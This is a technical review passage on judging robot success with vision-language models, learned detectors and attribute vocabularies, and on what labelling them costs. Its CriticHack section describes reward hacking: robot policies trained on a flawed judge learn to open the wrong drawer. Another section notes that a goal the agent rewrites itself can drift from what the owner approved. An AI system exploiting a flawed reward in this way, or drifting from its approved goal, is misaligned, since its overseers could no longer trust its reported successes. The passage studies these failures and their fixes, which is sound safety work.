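Each classifier in the previous section learned a single task from examples that people had labelled. Designers now often use a vision-language model instead, a general model that takes images and text as input and produces text. They give it a recording of the robot's attempt and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and ask whether the robot succeeded. Anyone can set a new goal by typing it, without labelling examples. The goal is still a predicate, but its meaning depends on how the model interprets the instruction.

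*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour. Developers use the verdicts to filter training data, reward policies, choose between candidate actions and compare finished policies. It finds that verdicts that are easier to obtain and more frequent are generally weaker evidence of whether the robot did the task. A person's verdict is closest to the intended goal but takes effort every time. A model can judge thousands of attempts with little human effort, but its accuracy depends on how well it generalises beyond its training data. *VLAW*, for example, reports that an off-the-shelf model was not accurate enough on its robot's tasks, so the developers trained it further on attempts they had labelled themselves.

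### Accuracy on recorded attempts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. The recordings come from 14 public sources, two of them simulated, and about three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Six judges were general vision-language models, two were models for robot work, and five were built specifically to detect robot failures.

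The test measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly. A judge that guesses at random or always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources. If it identified successes and failures equally well, and one attempt in ten succeeded, only 27% of the attempts it accepted would be real successes, by the base-rate arithmetic in the previous section.

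The average hides large differences between sources. These are four of them, with the two best judges:

| Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Mean of all 13 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with staged mistakes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Varied skills, with a person steering the robot | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Assembly with close-fitting parts | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

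Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of evidence a judge needs. Judges do well when they only need to see which object moved. They do little better than guessing when success depends on physical contact, such as whether a peg is fully in its hole, because the relevant evidence may occupy only a few dozen pixels. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly in the main test, and a later run of Gemma reached 0.61, which is still close to chance. The explanation fits these results, but it rests on reading examples, because nobody has labelled all the attempts by type of failure.

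Some of the errors may come from different definitions of success. For one source, Navasardyan and colleagues counted an attempt as failed if anything went wrong in any frame. By that rule, a robot that drops a cup, picks it up and puts it on a shelf has failed, even though the predicate "the cup is on the shelf" is true at the end.

All five specialist judges scored below the general models that their developers had started from, though two of the gaps were tiny. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in its developers' test were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" for all 30 failures and for 28 of the 30 successes.

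Results for another specialist judge depend heavily on the test. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to rate attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most public robot recordings show successes, so the team created failures by pairing a video with a different instruction or cutting it short. On their own test, the larger version, RoboReward-8B, had the smallest average error of 22 models, at 0.67 points, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5. But on FailBench it scored 0.62, below the 0.68 of the general model it was built from.

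The two tests require different kinds of answer, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. However, Lee and colleagues' results suggest why the advantage did not carry over. Their training reduced the average error by 0.23 points on the sources with manufactured failures, but by only 0.08 on a source where failures occurred naturally.

Newer general models are better at some parts of judging success. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. They did not report balanced accuracy, so their figures cannot be compared with the 0.77. Among attempts at the same task, the one to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete at least three quarters of the time, while random choice would find the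 most complete attempt less than half the time. That is accurate enough to help pick the best of several attempts or filter a dataset.

The same models were poor at detecting lost progress, such as when a robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24% of these setbacks when it was given the video as a sequence. When it compared two moments at a time, it detected 36%, but about two thirds of the setbacks it reported were not real. This would be a serious weakness in a system like the Attribute Planner, which relies on detecting when an attribute stops being true.

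### When the recording does not show the answer

Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B and found that the model tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl is visibly empty afterwards, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly inside it. In another, grapes appear to be between the gripper's jaws from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. The model again answered "success".

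Longer reasoning does not obviously make judgments more accurate. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, perhaps because harder cases prompted more reasoning.

Navasardyan and colleagues call the bias toward false positives systematic, which overstates their evidence. They read a small share of the errors, mostly from one model, and followed no fixed procedure. Two of the specialists had the opposite bias and rejected nearly everything. One source, a set of 30 staged kitchen failures, gives a rough figure for Gemini 3 Flash, which accepted 18 of them in the main test and 13 in a repeat. If the bias is common, it matters for training, where false positives usually do more harm than false negatives.

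Cropping the image helps a little. In one experiment, Gemini first saw four frames and the instruction, and marked the region it needed to see to judge success. It then judged the attempt from that region alone. Its mean score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong answers but made 160 correct ones wrong, and the score on assembly tasks rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. A majority vote of the three best judges also raised the score by about 0.02, at roughly three times the cost.

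Cropping an image cannot recover something the camera never recorded. In that case, the judge should report that it cannot tell, but Liang and colleagues found that none of the evaluators, as set up, could report a missing view. Most evaluators still reported progress when given pairs of images that contained no evidence about the task. Adding cameras improved the results for models with a separate input for each view.

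A detector with only two outputs, "success" and "failure", has to give one of them even when the evidence is missing. If the robot's arm hides the shelf, a third output, "not visible", would let the robot move its arm and look again.

### Training a robot with an imperfect judge

A judge with many errors can still train a useful policy. Lee and colleagues had a real robot arm practise two tasks and gave it rewards from different sources. They then measured its success rate over 20 trials:

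| Source of the reward | Putting a toy on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The judge that did better on their test also produced better policies. The same pattern held in simulation, where a judge's accuracy on recorded attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy it trained. They conclude that accuracy on recordings is a good guide to how well training will go.

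In their simulations, policies learned more slowly from a trained judge that answered only "success" or "failure" than from one that rated progress. But policies given the simulator's true yes-or-no result did well, so the difficulty was in training a reliable yes-or-no judge rather than in using a yes-or-no goal as the reward.

Lee and colleagues measured only how often the policies succeeded. *CriticHack* also measured which failures remained. Its main task is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet when the drawer above it is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot fails the task and opens the upper drawer by more than 20 mm. The researchers trained copies of one policy with different rewards, including the success probability from Robometer, a judge that sees eight frames of each attempt, and, for comparison, the simulator's own measure of task completion.

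The simulation columns show the starting rates, followed by the changes after training. The robot columns show actual rates over 120 trials on a real arm:

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |
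| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | Not tested | Not tested |

With Robometer, wrong-drawer failures increased as much as successes did. Both increased in all five training runs, so one unlucky run does not explain the result. On the real robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on true completion, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The two groups' success rates were too close to tell apart, so a developer who tracked only success would have missed the problem.

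### How training multiplies the wrong outcome

Before training, Robometer had also passed the usual test of a judge. It scored a random success above a random failure, both by the starting policy, with a probability of .850. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, the probability was .539, barely above chance.

The overall figure looks good because wrong-drawer failures were rare. The starting policy failed 424 times, and 352 of these were other failures, such as barely moving any drawer. Robometer ranked successes above these with a probability of .914. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how common each type of failure was:

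(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

Wrong-drawer failures contribute only 17% of the total. Robometer could have ranked every one of them above every success and still scored .759.

*CriticHack* explains the growth of these failures with a training objective that rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies each attempt's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the scores change the policy more.

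In an invented case, the robot opens the correct drawer in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong one in 14%, and fails in some other way in 69%. Suppose every attempt of a given type gets the same score, and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 0.17 | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Wrong drawer | 0.14 | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
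| Other failure | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 0.41 |

The products add up to 2.50, and dividing each by this total gives the new shares. Successes double, but wrong-drawer failures also rise by almost 80%. The judge scores the correct drawer 0.05 higher than the wrong one, but both scores are far above the starting average of 0.38, so both outcomes gain share from the other failures. If the judge had also given the wrong drawer 0.20, its share would have fallen to 0.10.

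Light training makes an outcome more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace, but under heavy training the very highest scores matter most. In a second version of the drawer task, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest opened the wrong drawer. Training that concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour caused wrong-drawer failures to dominate and success to fall.

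The formula is exact only for an idealised policy that reweights attempts it could already make, but real training also produces new behaviour. The researchers tested the rule on another task, where the robot must stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by position, so when it stacked the decoy, it was mostly in place of the red cube, and the rule compares the scores of those two outcomes. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Training raised them from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced them from 18% to zero in the other two.

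Across nine studies, the rule correctly predicted whether a reward would increase wrong-object failures, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. Using the rule requires labeling between 120 and 512 attempts by the starting policy and comparing the average scores of the outcomes, whereas a single training run used 5,040 attempts. But the rule covers only the types of failure that people think to label separately.

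This result qualifies Lee and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't overturn it. A more accurate judge may well produce more successes on average. But a judge with high overall accuracy can still score a rare failure almost as highly as success, and training can make that failure common.

### Taking away the reward for the wrong object

*CriticHack* also tested a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the software copies the final scene and, in the copy, returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position. It does the same for the earlier frames given to Robometer, which then scores the new images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer when told to open the middle one, these images show the upper drawer back in its starting position and the middle drawer still closed, so the attempt looks like a failure.

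With this change, the average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from .61 to .19, below the average of .27 for all attempts. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the real robot, these policies opened the correct drawer in 18.3% of trials and the wrong one in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, the change eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%.

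In one further test, rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. In another, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers and so lost their reward too.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back, so it cannot correct the rewards of a robot that learns in a real kitchen. Such a simulator can often compute a simple predicate such as "the middle drawer is open" directly, so the repair is most useful for goals that are hard to write as a formula, as long as it is clear which objects they involve.

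When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It apparently identified the task as opening a drawer, but not which drawer. A vocabulary of human-defined attributes might avoid this confusion. If each drawer had its own attribute, people would label examples of both, and a detector that confused them would do badly when tested. This would work only if someone had thought to include the upper drawer in the vocabulary.

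### The failures that remain after training

A judge can also become less reliable during training even when its verdicts aren't used to train the policy. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot's policy to place a cube in a shallow tray. They trained it only on successes that the simulator had confirmed, while a fixed vision-language model judged the same attempts from a low camera in front of the tray.

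They looked closely at failures in which the robot holds the cube above the floor of the tray without letting go. These are the figures per 1,000 attempts, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 668 | 970 |
| Failures with the cube still in the gripper | 159 | 18 |
| Of these, failures that the judge accepted | 50 | 9 |

The trained policy failed much less often, so far fewer failures got past the judge. But the judge accepted about half of the failures that remained, up from 31% for the untrained policy. The main reason seems to be the height of the cube, because once the cube is below the rim, the rim hides the gap underneath it. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with the cube above it. The cube was below the rim in 31% of the untrained policy's failures and 53%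 of the trained policy's.

Training had removed more of the obvious failures than of the subtle ones, so a test on the untrained policy's failures would have overstated the judge's reliability for the trained policy. The judge had not changed, and the policy had not learned to fool it.

The evidence comes from one judge, one camera and one task, and training adjusted only the settings of a scripted controller. Successful and failed placements used the same height setting, so learning to release the cube lower could also have lowered the release height in failed placements. Refitting the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, raised the judge's acceptance rate to 41%, so more than half of the increase came from the fitting procedure. A neural network policy might not show the same shift.

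Guan and colleagues also tested what happens when a judge selects the training examples. In one setting, the policy succeeded in 75.8% of its final attempts. When they randomly shuffled the judge's verdicts among the real successes and, separately, among the real failures, keeping the number of correct and incorrect verdicts in each round the same, success rose to 92.8%. This supports the earlier finding with language models that consistent errors do more damage than random ones, though the effect was clear in only four of eight settings.

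Adding a second camera worked better than making the judge's threshold stricter. In a stacking task, a policy trained on the judge's verdicts reached 91.4% success. A much stricter threshold reduced this to 72.8%, because the judge then rejected about two thirds of real successes. Keeping the original threshold but checking each accepted attempt from a second camera gave 93.8%. In the tray task with the same judge, the stricter threshold raised success from 75.6% to 89.2%, while the second camera raised it to 94.0%.

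## The cost of labelling and ways to reduce it

The general judges in the previous section are appealing largely because nobody has to label examples for them. A detector for human-defined attributes normally needs labels, and the number it needs determines whether a vocabulary is practical outside a simulator.

### What people have to label

Each training example for the Attribute Planner's detector requires one judgment per attribute. In block stacking, 10,000 examples with 36 attributes require 360,000 judgments, or 100 hours of work at one second each. The detector trained on that many examples was the weaker of two, with an error rate of 1.4%. The better one used a million examples, which would take a person 10,000 hours to label, or about five years of full-time work.

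Nobody seems to have done this labelling by hand. Zhang and colleagues refer to "hand-labeled" pairs when they describe the method, but they mention no human labellers in the experiments. The simulator tracks every block's position, so a program could compute all the attributes, and almost certainly did. The 100 hours are therefore an estimate of the labelling time the detector would need with real blocks. Human labels would also contain mistakes. If a person gets one judgment in 100 wrong, about 30% of the examples (1 − 0.99³⁶) would have at least one wrong label.

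A person could label these attributes faster by marking where the four blocks are in each image and letting a program work out the relations. This would take 40,000 marks, or about 22 hours at two seconds each. It doesn't work for an attribute such as "the glass is clean", which a person has to judge directly.

The number of attributes that relate objects to one another grows quickly as objects are added. The total of 36 attributes for four blocks is consistent with three relations for each of the 12 ordered pairs. Eight blocks would have 56 ordered pairs and 168 attributes, and labelling 10,000 examples would take 467 hours.

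More varied surroundings also require more examples, since a detector trained in one kitchen by daylight may fail in another at night. Rare conditions take a lot of work to label even in a single kitchen. If 1% of the images show a broken glass, someone has to look through about 10,000 random images to find 100 that do. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) avoids this by choosing separate images for each concept, starting with up to 500 that appear to show it. It stops at about 1,000 images per concept because labelling everything was too expensive, even with software doing the labelling. With 1,000 images per concept, the block vocabulary would need 36,000 judgments, or 10 hours at one second each. That paper studied image classifiers, though, and a planner may need more accurate attributes.

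Changing the vocabulary requires more labelling. Adding "the cup is on a tray" takes another 10,000 judgments, or nearly three hours, even if the designers saved all the images. If people decide that a cup on a tray no longer counts as "on the shelf", someone has to recheck every example where "on the shelf" was labelled true. A new attribute also splits the attribute sets in the transition table, so the old success rates no longer apply.

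### One goal or a whole vocabulary

Classifiers for a single goal need far fewer labels. Singh and colleagues write that VICE usually needs about 50,000 success images, although elsewhere in the paper they say "several thousand". The original experiments by Fu and colleagues used 1,000 success images for the maze, 10,000 for pushing and 500 recorded states for the walking robot. On their real robot, Singh and colleagues used only 80 success images per task, and a person answered 25 yes-or-no questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book.

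Each of these sets covers one goal. Pictures of a mug on a coaster do not teach a classifier to recognise a mug in a sink, while a finished vocabulary can express thousands of goals. Even so, the vocabulary is hard to justify by counting labels. At 155 labels per goal, 360,000 judgments would pay for about 2,300 separate goals, more than most owners would ever set. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the vocabulary, because someone has to arrange a scene for each success image.)

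The vocabulary's main advantage is speed. Each real-robot task took 90 minutes to four hours of training, whereas a planner with a trained vocabulary can start on a new goal immediately.

### Asking only about informative states

Many labels are wasted on states that the detector already recognises. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, trained game-playing agents whose policies see only the predicted values of concepts that people have chosen, which play the same role as attributes. Their method spreads the labelling budget over several rounds:

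1. Run the current policy and keep a random 2% to 10% of the states it visits, because consecutive states are nearly identical.
2. Train several detectors on the labels so far, and request labels for the states on which they disagree most.
3. Train the main detector on all the labels, then hold it fixed while the policy continues to learn.

For a concept with separate categories, disagreement is 1 minus the share of detectors that give the most common answer. If three of five detectors output "on the shelf" and two do not, disagreement is 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0, and nobody needs to label the state. Labelling in rounds matters because a better policy reaches states that an early policy never reaches.

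This table compares the method with labelling the same number of states at random. Reward is a percentage of the maximum:

| Game | States labelled | Reward, random states | Reward, chosen states | Concept errors, random states | Concept errors, chosen states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 300 | 89% | 99% | 27% | 5% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 98% | 99% | 2% | 0% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 96% | 100% | 14% | 5% |
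| Pong | 5,000 | 94% | 100% | 60% | 24% |

An earlier method with no limit on labels used between one and 15 million labelled states per game. In DoorKey, where an agent fetches a key to open a door, each state has 12 concepts, so labelling 300 states takes 3,600 judgments, or one hour at one per second. If a household vocabulary needed that few labels, it would take fewer labels than training a separate classifier for each goal after about 23 goals instead of 2,300. But DoorKey is a tiny grid, and a kitchen would surely need more labels.

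The Pong results suggest that the agent's score can be a poor basis for setting the labelling budget. With randomly chosen states, the agent earned 94% of the maximum reward while 60% of its concept values were wrong. Even the better method left 24% wrong. A person who read those values to understand the agent would often be misled. If the purpose of the labels is control, designers should keep labelling until the detector is accurate, even if the agent already performs well.

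These agents also had no reason to exploit the detector, because their rewards came from the games. The Attribute Planner's policy can get its reward from the detector, so the labelling questions would need to cover likely successes as well as disagreements.

Ye and colleagues took their labels from the games' internal data to simulate a person who makes no mistakes. They also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the labeller. With its labels, the agents earned 83% of the maximum reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25% in the other three games. GPT-4o was wrong about whether the door was open 38% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its DoorKey labels had an overall error rate of 30%, and the detector trained on them had an error rate of 31%. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but a detector trained on its labels would still learn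 the model's definition of an open door, which may differ from the owner's.

A mixture of human and model labels may be enough. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) found in *Concepts Worth Having* that adding human labels for as little as 1% of the data gave image classifiers more accurate concepts than model labels alone. For 10,000 block-stacking states, labelling 1% means labelling 100 states, which takes 3,600 judgments, or one hour.

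### Starting with a few attributes

People can also save labels by starting with a few attributes and refining them where aliasing appears, as Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2018. For towers of blocks, the 12 attributes of the form "blue is on top of yellow" might be enough to start with, and they would take a third of the labelling.

They did not test the idea, and aliasing is hard to recognise. A transition that succeeds 80% of the time may be aliased or may just be a difficult movement. Designers could tell the two apart by training a model to predict from the image whether an attempt will succeed. If it predicts better than the average success rate in the transition table, the image contains relevant information that the attributes leave out. A person could then compare some successes and failures and name the difference, perhaps "the blue block is in the right-hand column".

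With this approach, people still choose and define every attribute, and aliasing reveals only details that affect whether a movement works. A robot can break a glass and still get the cup onto the shelf just as reliably, so aliasing would never prompt anyone to add an attribute for the glasses. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the choice of concepts to reduce manual work, but it could miss the glasses too if it selects concepts by what matters for the agent's decisions.

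### Extracting the goal from an instruction

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, use no human labels at all. In their system, StateFactory, a language model reads a text description of the current situation and turns it into a list of objects with attributes, such as "mug; location: on the table". It turns the instruction into a goal state in the same format. For each object in the goal, the software finds the best match in the current state:

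match = similarity of the objects' names × average similarity of their attribute values

The reward is the average match over all the objects in the goal.

StateFactory's rewards followed true progress with an error of 0.297 on 2,454 recorded attempts in five text environments, where 0 means perfect agreement and about 0.71 means no correlation. The best language-model judge had an error of 0.322, and a reward model trained on all five environments had an error of 0.282. Reward models trained on only one environment did well there, but their error more than doubled in the others.

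The system was much more accurate when it divided the description into objects and their attributes. Its error was 0.57 when it compared raw text, 0.35 when it listed objects without separating their attributes, and 0.30 when it separated them. Adding StateFactory's rewards to a standard language-model agent raised its success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks from 34% to 56%.

The result is a graded score, whereas a predicate is either true or false. Suppose the goal is "the cup is on the shelf and the cupboard door is closed". The cup is on the shelf, but the door is open, and the software gives "open" and "closed" a similarity of 0.4 because the two words occur in similar contexts. The reward is then (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, with no clear line between finished and nearly finished.

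StateFactory also rewrites the goal state at every step, using the latest observation and action. Shen and colleagues do this because a goal fixed at the start cannot be adjusted when the situation changes. With rewriting, "a mug" can become a particular mug once the agent has found one. Inferring the goal this way raised the error by only 0.02 compared with using the final state of an expert's attempt, which is good evidence that the inferred goals were mostly right on average. But an owner who approved "the cup is on the shelf" has no guarantee that the agent is still pursuing that goal ten steps later. Since the rewriting depends on what the agent has done, the agent's own actions can also influence its goal.

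### Letting a model invent attributes

Predicate invention systems go further by having a model propose the vocabulary. Nobody labels the predicates that UniPred invents, because their classifiers learn from the actions in the demonstrations. If the language model predicts that picking up a toy makes a predicate false and wiping the table leaves it unchanged, the classifier has to output "true" before each pick-up and "false" after it, and the same value before and after each wipe.

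UniPred replaces labelling with other manual work. For each of two real-robot tasks, Wang and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations by steering the arm, and cut the videos into actions by hand. UniPred produced workable plans from images in 92% of new table-cleaning tasks and 98% of new tasks that involved retrieving objects from clutter. When the robot carried out these plans, most failures came from misclassified predicates in unfamiliar states.

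They also tested Pix2Pred, in which a vision-language model both proposes the predicates and decides when they are true. It failed to propose some essential ones, such as "the hand is empty". When given the correct predicates, it planned successfully in 33% of new table-cleaning tasks and 18% of new retrieval tasks. Supplying the correct values for just one relation, whether the robot is near the box, raised these figures to 73% and 87%. A few well-chosen corrections can therefore improve planning greatly, although in this case someone had to supply the correct value for every image at test time.

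*ExoPredicator* (2025) turns a vision-language model's proposals into short Python programs, which a programmer can read, unlike a neural classifier. People still supply the goal predicate, as in UniPred. However, the project simplified perception, which would normally require most of the labels.

The strongest recent result comes from a method that needs hardly any human input. *Write Once, Plan Many* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model a specification of the domain and one practice scene without a solution. The vision-language model writes reusable programs for perception and planning. It also writes a renderer and a model of how the domain changes, which provide feedback on whether those programs work. The resulting systems planned successfully 99.3% of the time across 15 variants of 2D and 3D domains, compared with 80.9% for the best earlier method that also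 wrote one program per domain. In domains like these, labelling is no longer a serious obstacle. People still write the specification, so their control depends on how precisely it defines the conditions they care about.

### What people give up

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the two extremes. When people label every concept, users have good reason to trust the concepts, but the cost is enormous. When nobody labels them, learning is efficient and trust falls. The methods above differ in which decisions they leave to people:

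| Method | Who chooses the attributes | What determines when an attribute is true | Who states the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute Planner, as designed | People | Human labels for every training state | People, using attributes |
| Label-efficient learning (Ye and colleagues) | People | Human labels for a few hundred or thousand states | The game's reward |
| UniPred | People for goals, a language model for most of the rest | Demonstrations, for the invented attributes | People, using attributes |
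| StateFactory | A language model | A language model | People write an instruction, and a language model interprets it |

Asking about fewer states gives up the least. People still define every attribute, and the saving comes from not repeating themselves.

UniPred's classifiers are less closely tied to what people mean, because training only requires a predicate to change at the right moments. A classifier could therefore respond to anything else that changes at the same moments. This matters more for a predicate that is used to state the goal or protect something than for one that only helps the planner find a route.

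An owner can read StateFactory's goal in ordinary words, but the goal is not human-defined because a model chooses the words, decides which details to include and judges when they apply.

### What checking would cost

People can recover some of this control by checking a model's decisions instead of making them all. The quickest check, reading the extracted goal before the agent starts, might take five seconds. If the system rewrites the goal at each of 50 steps, reading every version would take about four minutes per task, and few owners would do that for long. To reduce this work, the software could request approval only when a condition changes.

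Checking an invented predicate takes slightly longer. The evaluation in *SkillWrapper* (2025) counts an invented predicate as correct if it means the same as the intended one or the opposite. Comparing names this way is quick, but it does not test the predicate's classifier. A person could instead look at 20 states that the classifier accepts and 20 that it rejects, and try to describe the difference. If nobody can describe it, designers might still use the predicate for planning but should keep it out of goals.

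Measuring a detector's accuracy takes a larger sample. Suppose a person checks 300 random states in which the detector reports that an attribute is true, and finds no mistakes. If 1% of such reports were false, a sample with no mistakes would occur only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably below 1%. Checking all 36 block attributes this way takes 10,800 judgments, or three hours. Checking five attributes used to state goals or protect something takes 25 minutes. The states have to come from the current policy's attempts, and someone has to repeat the check after further training, because training changes which mistakes remain.

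Random samples are much less useful for finding rare harms that the detector misses. If one in a thousand states that the detector classifies as "no glass is broken" contains a broken glass, a random sample of 300 of those states has a 74% chance of including none with a broken glass. It would be better to put broken glasses on the counter and check whether the detector reports them.

Neither these checks nor more labelling would reveal that the vocabulary has no attribute for the glasses. To find such a gap, someone has to watch the robot work or think through what it could damage.
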